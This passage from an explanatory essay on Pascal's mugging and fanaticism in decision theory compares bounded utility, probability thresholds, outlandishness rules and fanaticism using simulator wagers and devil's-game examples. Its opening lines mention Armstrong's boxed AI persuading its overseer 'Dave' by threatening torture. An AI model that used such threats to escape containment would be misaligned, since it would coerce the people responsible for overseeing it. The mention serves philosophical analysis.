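Many people might make that choice about their own lives. A ceiling on how good things can get is harder to defend when the payoff is other people's lives, since the millionth person to be rescued has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a floor on how bad things can get, because further years of misery don't seem to matter less. Without a floor, Armstrong's boxed AI could still persuade Dave by threatening longer torture, even if no promise of happiness would.

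Above a certain level, a ceiling also makes a person nearly indifferent between vast goods. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom ten billion happy years is extremely close to the ceiling, and offer them a choice between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

This person chooses A. The extra second of misery outweighs 70 more orders of magnitude of happiness, although each has an even chance of happening.

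Their most careful argument against timidity uses a raffle. Suppose you have a 0.1 probability of winning, and a machine will save 1,000 lives if you do. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but the new machine has a 1 per cent chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. That seems a clear improvement. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099, and nobody if there is a fault. If each change was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. A sufficiently timid person has to deny that it is better, so they must reject at least one change that makes the machine save ten times as many lives, or one fewer in the unlikely event of a fault.

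A ceiling on the value of the whole world makes the value of helping people on Earth depend strangely on distant events. Suppose an altruist applies the formula to all happiness, and other galaxies already contain 99B happy days. Another happy day on Earth then adds about one ten-thousandth of what it would add in an empty universe. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be a trivial achievement just because life went well in remote galaxies long ago.

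The same background changes the simulator wager. This altruist's world is already worth 0.99B, so a simulator that creates unlimited happiness can add at most 0.01B. A simulator that creates unlimited misery could lower the total almost to −B, a loss of nearly 1.99B. Punishment therefore counts about 199 times as much as reward. Even if rewards for volunteering were a hundred times as likely as punishments, the altruist should stay at home. In an empty universe, the same odds would favour volunteering if the probabilities were large enough to outweigh what the altruist gives up by volunteering.

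Bounded utility can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. Its citizens can choose between an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good and one that modestly benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world's utility is already so close to the upper bound that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. Bounded utility may therefore require the citizens to choose the second action, even though they think the conspiracy theory is wildly improbable.

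### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this rule and named it Nicolausian discounting. Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that rational people may follow it, and Kosonen has published arguments on both sides. In the simplest version, a person chooses a threshold, assumes that nothing less probable will happen, and maximizes expected utility. With a threshold of one in a billion, Pascal can ignore Bostrom's mugger without putting a ceiling on value.

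But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the chance that some simulator rewards volunteering is 0.00005, as in the earlier example, and that this chance is divided equally among a million kinds of simulator. Each kind then has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below the threshold. A person who considers the kinds one at a time can ignore them all and stay at home, while a person who groups them has to count the reward. The same problem arises with ordinary outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could go in billions of slightly different ways, and if each is improbable enough, the rule requires ignoring them all.

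Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with *tail discounting*, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. The person ignores a payoff only if the total probability of getting that payoff *or anything better* is below the threshold, and ignores a loss only if the total probability of that loss or anything worse is below it. Ignored outcomes can still break ties. Under this rule, the number of kinds of simulator no longer matters. The chance of a reward at least as good as the one on offer is 0.00005, so the person cannot ignore it.

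The threshold remains hard to defend. Under this rule, creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. When probabilities are just above the threshold, someone who follows the rule is as easy to persuade as any fanatic. In the devil's game, someone with a threshold of one in a billion makes about 20,700 trades before stopping, which leaves them with roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of survival.

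Yoaav Isaacs objects that people who ignore small probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and accept terrible risks for almost nothing. Suppose a button pays one cent and has a one in ten billion chance of killing whoever presses it. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would press it. If they treat each press as a separate choice and press it a hundred billion times, the payments add up to a billion dollars, but their chance of surviving is about one in 22,000.

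They could avoid this by considering all the presses together, since the combined risk is far above the threshold. But they would then need to know which choices to group together. A lifetime of crossing roads can be described as one series of risks or as many thousands of separate ones, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either description.

A trader can exploit someone who follows this rule when new information changes the probabilities. Suppose a ticket wins a trillion dollars if two draws both succeed, and each has a one in 100,000 chance. The overall chance is one in ten billion, so a person with the same threshold will sell the ticket for a cent. If the first draw succeeds, the chance of winning rises to one in 100,000. The ticket is now worth ten million dollars to them, so they will pay $100,000 to get it back. Over a million rounds, the trader pays $10,000 and collects about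 $1 million. A person who plans ahead can refuse to sell, but only by giving weight to a ticket that is worth nothing under the rule.

Discounting also fails to cover small *differences* in probability. Someone might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a pact like Alexander's will give them an afterlife of 10²⁰ happy days even if they don't volunteer, and that volunteering would raise this chance by one in a trillion. A 30 per cent chance is too large to ignore, so the afterlife stays in the calculation, and volunteering is worth an expected 100 million happy days. Real long shots often have this form. A single vote, for example, slightly changes a candidate's substantial chance of winning.

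A rule could instead ignore every sufficiently small shift in probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism this generally requires giving up very plausible principles. Suppose a person would always accept a one in 1,000 risk, no matter how much is at stake, in exchange for one more happy year for certain. They currently expect 2,000 happy years in each of 1,000 equally likely states of the world.

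1. A trader offers to add a year in every state and take away 2,000 years in state 1. The person accepts, because the loss has only a one in 1,000 chance of affecting them.
2. The trader makes the same offer for state 2, then for state 3, and so on.
3. After 1,000 trades, every state has gained 1,000 years and lost 2,000.

The person has traded a certain 2,000 happy years for a certain 1,000, even though each trade seemed to them an improvement. The same scheme works with a smaller probability if the trader uses more states. A person with bounded utility can avoid this by refusing some of the trades, but they must then let a small risk outweigh a sure gain.

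### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

Patrick Kaczmarek thinks that improbability is the wrong test. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two requests for his pocket change:

- **Mugger.** A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- **Moonshot.** A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

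Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would back away from the mugger but play the warlord's game, and he expects many people to agree. A probability threshold can't explain this, because the two good outcomes are about equally improbable. The difference is that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit our understanding of the world, whereas a working spell would mean that our understanding was wrong.

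He first considers letting people ignore an event if it would require a large enough change to their picture of the world. This goes wrong for anyone who is undecided between two pictures. Suppose you think string theory and a rival theory are each 50 per cent likely, and you have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if the rival is true. The disaster would break the laws of nature according to the rival theory, so it seems quite far-fetched when averaged across the two theories, but you obviously shouldn't switch the device on. Averaging can even lead someone to bet everything on the prediction of a theory they think is 2 per cent likely, because it lies between the predictions of two theories they think are 49 per cent likely each.

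Kaczmarek's final rule therefore depends on credence in whole models of the world. A person may ignore an outcome if it happens only in models that they scarcely believe and that together get a tiny share of their credence. Kaczmarek says Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* also lets people ignore what is far-fetched rather than what is merely improbable. But on his reading of Smith, the two would disagree about whether it is rational to ignore the chance of saving the children in Moonshot.

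Whether a simulator is outlandish then depends on the person considering it. Kaczmarek counts being a brain in a vat as outlandish even if it breaks no law of nature, because he would be wrong about his dog, his radio and his place in the world. A simulated copy of a person would be wrong about much the same things. But Bostrom and Schwitzgebel take the simulation hypothesis seriously, and the volunteering example put the chance that simulators exist and can model and reach us at one in 400. Someone who assigns that probability can't dismiss simulators merely because they are strange.

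This also weakens Kaczmarek's verdict on the mugger. If the mugger claims to operate the computer that runs our world, rather than to cast spells, his story fits a model that some philosophers take seriously. Kaczmarek expects a mugger who keeps raising the reward to eventually have to invoke something fantastic, because our understanding of the world limits what any individual can do. That limit is very high for a simulator. By Bostrom's estimates, a computer with the mass of a large planet could, in about a second, perform enough operations for 10²⁰ days of human thought. A promise of 3^^^3 days would require a different kind of world, but Tegmark's multiverse contains such worlds.

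A sceptic could find simulators credible but still think it outlandish that one of them rewards volunteering. They could treat the reward as an unlikely possibility within a model they take seriously, like snow in a weather model, or as a separate model they scarcely believe. Kaczmarek's rule permits ignoring the reward only in the second case. The rule therefore needs a way to decide how finely to divide models, much as the threshold rule needed a way to divide outcomes.

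Kaczmarek leans towards permitting people to ignore outlandish possibilities without requiring it, but he notices a difficulty. Suppose two outlandish bets win in the same circumstances, but one has twice the payoff. A person who may ignore either possibility could ignore the better bet and take the worse one. Requiring everyone to ignore both would remove the difficulty, but it would also forbid anyone to gamble on outlandish possibilities.

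### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes that these alternatives are worse than fanaticism itself. His main example, *Dyson's Wager*, is a choice between two charities rather than an encounter with a mugger. You have $2,000 to give. One charity will spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your donation will lead to a way of running blissful minds on positronium, and so to arbitrarily many happy lives. However small that chance, a fanatic gives to the research if the number of possible lives is large enough.

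Dyson's Wager is harder to reject than a mugging because its payoff depends on positronium rather than on an agent. No one is predicting how donors will respond, so a policy of refusing threats would deter no one, and no one is making promises that the donor could suspect of being lies.

One argument for fanaticism starts from *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Kosonen presents a version with a distant planet that you can't affect, which can be illustrated with a 100-sided die. You can create one happy life for certain, or 101 happy lives only if the die lands on 1. The number of happy lives that the planet's inhabitants will create depends on the same roll.

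| | Die lands on 1 | Die lands on k, from 2 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice on Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Risky choice on Earth | 101 | 0 |
| The distant planet | 0 | k − 1 |
| Total with the safe choice | 1 | k |
| Total with the risky choice | 101 | k − 1 |

With the safe choice, the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The risky choice has the same possible totals and probabilities, except that 101 replaces 100, so its distribution is better. If events on the planet shouldn't affect what you do, the risky choice must also be better when the planet is empty. The same argument works with a smaller probability and a larger reward if the die has more sides.

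Anyone who accepts dominance but rejects fanaticism has to let things they can't change affect their choice. Wilkinson's example is ancient Egypt. A non-fanatic might have to choose the risky option because they are unsure how well life went there, even though they know they would choose the safe one whatever an archaeologist discovered. The forum post *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains another of his objections. If you reject fanaticism, then somewhere between certainty and a tiny probability there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no value at the lower one is better than even a minuscule value at the higher one.

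The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found a weakness in the argument from distant places. His *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines Wilkinson's version and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. Kosonen explains Russell's result with two planets that each play a St Petersburg game decided by the same dime. If the dime first lands heads on toss n, each planet gets 2ⁿ happy lives. Both games are then replaced with ones that also use a penny. The penny toss decides which planet gets a single happy life and which gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

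- Each planet now has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on. Before, these numbers were 2, 4 and 8, so each planet's prospects are worse.
- The total is 1 + 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹, exactly what it was before.

If each planet's prospects are worse and neither planet's prospects should affect how we judge the other's, the new arrangement should be worse overall. But it always produces the same number of lives. Someone who accepts dominance therefore can't always ignore distant places. Defenders of fanaticism can say that people should ignore distant places only when what happens there is statistically independent of their own gamble. Wilkinson has shown that this weaker principle is enough for his conclusion, but defenders still have to explain why independence should matter so much.

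Fanatics can also be exploited. Suppose a fanatic owns a St Petersburg game improved by one extra happy life. Whatever finite prize it produces, they will then pay $100 to exchange the prize for a new, ordinary St Petersburg game, because they value that game above any finite outcome. They foresee this exchange, and they prefer the improved game to the ordinary one. So they pay $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible, even though they could have kept the improved game for free by declining every offer.

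Beckstead and Thomas add that fanatics will find it hard to stop at finite rewards. If a tiny chance of a large finite reward is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward should be better still. They imagine that our descendants could either build an extremely good utopia or spend the same resources looking for a way to create infinite value. Their scientists are almost certain that no such way exists. If the descendants are fanatics, they keep searching even as success looks less and less likely, and they never build the utopia.

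A fanatic could try to resist muggers by allowing for mistakes in estimating tiny probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, with a friend, Arnauld, suggesting this to Pascal. In the simplest example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart, so the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then offers a reward whose expected value, given that estimate, is 1.5 days, in return for a wallet worth one day.

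- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. Its true expected value is about 0.75 of a day, so he should plan to refuse.
- If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. Its true expected value is about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

Pascal should therefore hand his wallet only to the muggers who look *least* trustworthy. Russell admits this is bizarre, but it follows because a very low guess is probably too low. Even when Pascal's guess is high, the correction is only a factor of about two, so he should still accept an offer with an estimated value of 100 days. A stronger tendency to overestimate would justify a larger correction, but Russell finds that no correction in these models removes the problem, because a large enough promise outweighs any finite correction.

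### One wager under four rules

Suppose a simulator might reward you for giving up one happy day to volunteer. As before, the chance that simulators exist and can model and reach you is 0.0025. If they do, the chance that one rewards volunteering is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance that one punishes it is half that. The reward or punishment is 10²⁰ happy days, or their equivalent in misery. The values are therefore:

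p = 2 × 10⁻¹², q = 10⁻¹², V = 10²⁰ and c = 1.

| Rule | Value of volunteering, in happy days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ − 1, or about 100 million | Volunteer |
| Bounded utility, with a ceiling of a million days | 10⁻¹² × 10⁶ − 1, or about −1 | Stay at home |
| Ignoring probabilities below one in a billion | −1 | Stay at home |
| Ignoring outlandish possibilities, if the simulator counts as outlandish | −1 | May stay at home |
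| Ignoring outlandish possibilities, if it doesn't | about 100 million | Volunteer |

A much higher ceiling changes the verdict for bounded utility. The person should volunteer if the ceiling is above about a trillion happy days, or 2.7 billion years. That is enormous for one person's life but low for an altruist, since the people alive today will together live more than a hundred trillion days.

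The threshold rule is sensitive to where the threshold is set. If the threshold were 1.5 in a trillion, the person would count the reward and ignore the punishment, and volunteering would be worth about 200 million days. They would volunteer even if the punishment were a thousand times as large as the reward. With a threshold below one in a trillion, they would count both and, given the original probabilities and payoffs, would agree with the fanatic.

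Kaczmarek's rule gives no clear answer until the person decides what counts as a model. A credence of 0.0025 in simulators seems too large to call tiny, and the computers Bostrom describes could simulate 10²⁰ days of life. Only the simulator's interest in volunteering might still be outlandish.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that a person who is unsure which rule is right will end up acting like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas had already given a proof for a limited case, in which the person is unsure between theories of value that each maximize expected utility. If the person also maximizes expected utility, and prefers an option whenever some of the theories favour it and none opposes it, their own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight on every theory they give any credence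 to. The sum is therefore unbounded if any of those functions is unbounded.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.99 to a theory with a ceiling of a million days and 0.01 to one with no ceiling. Volunteering is worse by about one day under the bounded theory and better by about 100 million days under the unbounded one. The weighted total favours volunteering by about a million days, so a 1 per cent doubt about the ceiling is enough to outweigh the bounded theory.

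The proof doesn't cover someone attracted to rules that ignore small or outlandish probabilities, because those rules don't maximize expected utility over all outcomes. One could also reject the weighted sum. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on whichever theory one finds most probable, which would let this person stay at home. But someone only 51 per cent confident in the ceiling would also have to stay at home, and would give no weight to the theory they thought 49 per cent likely.
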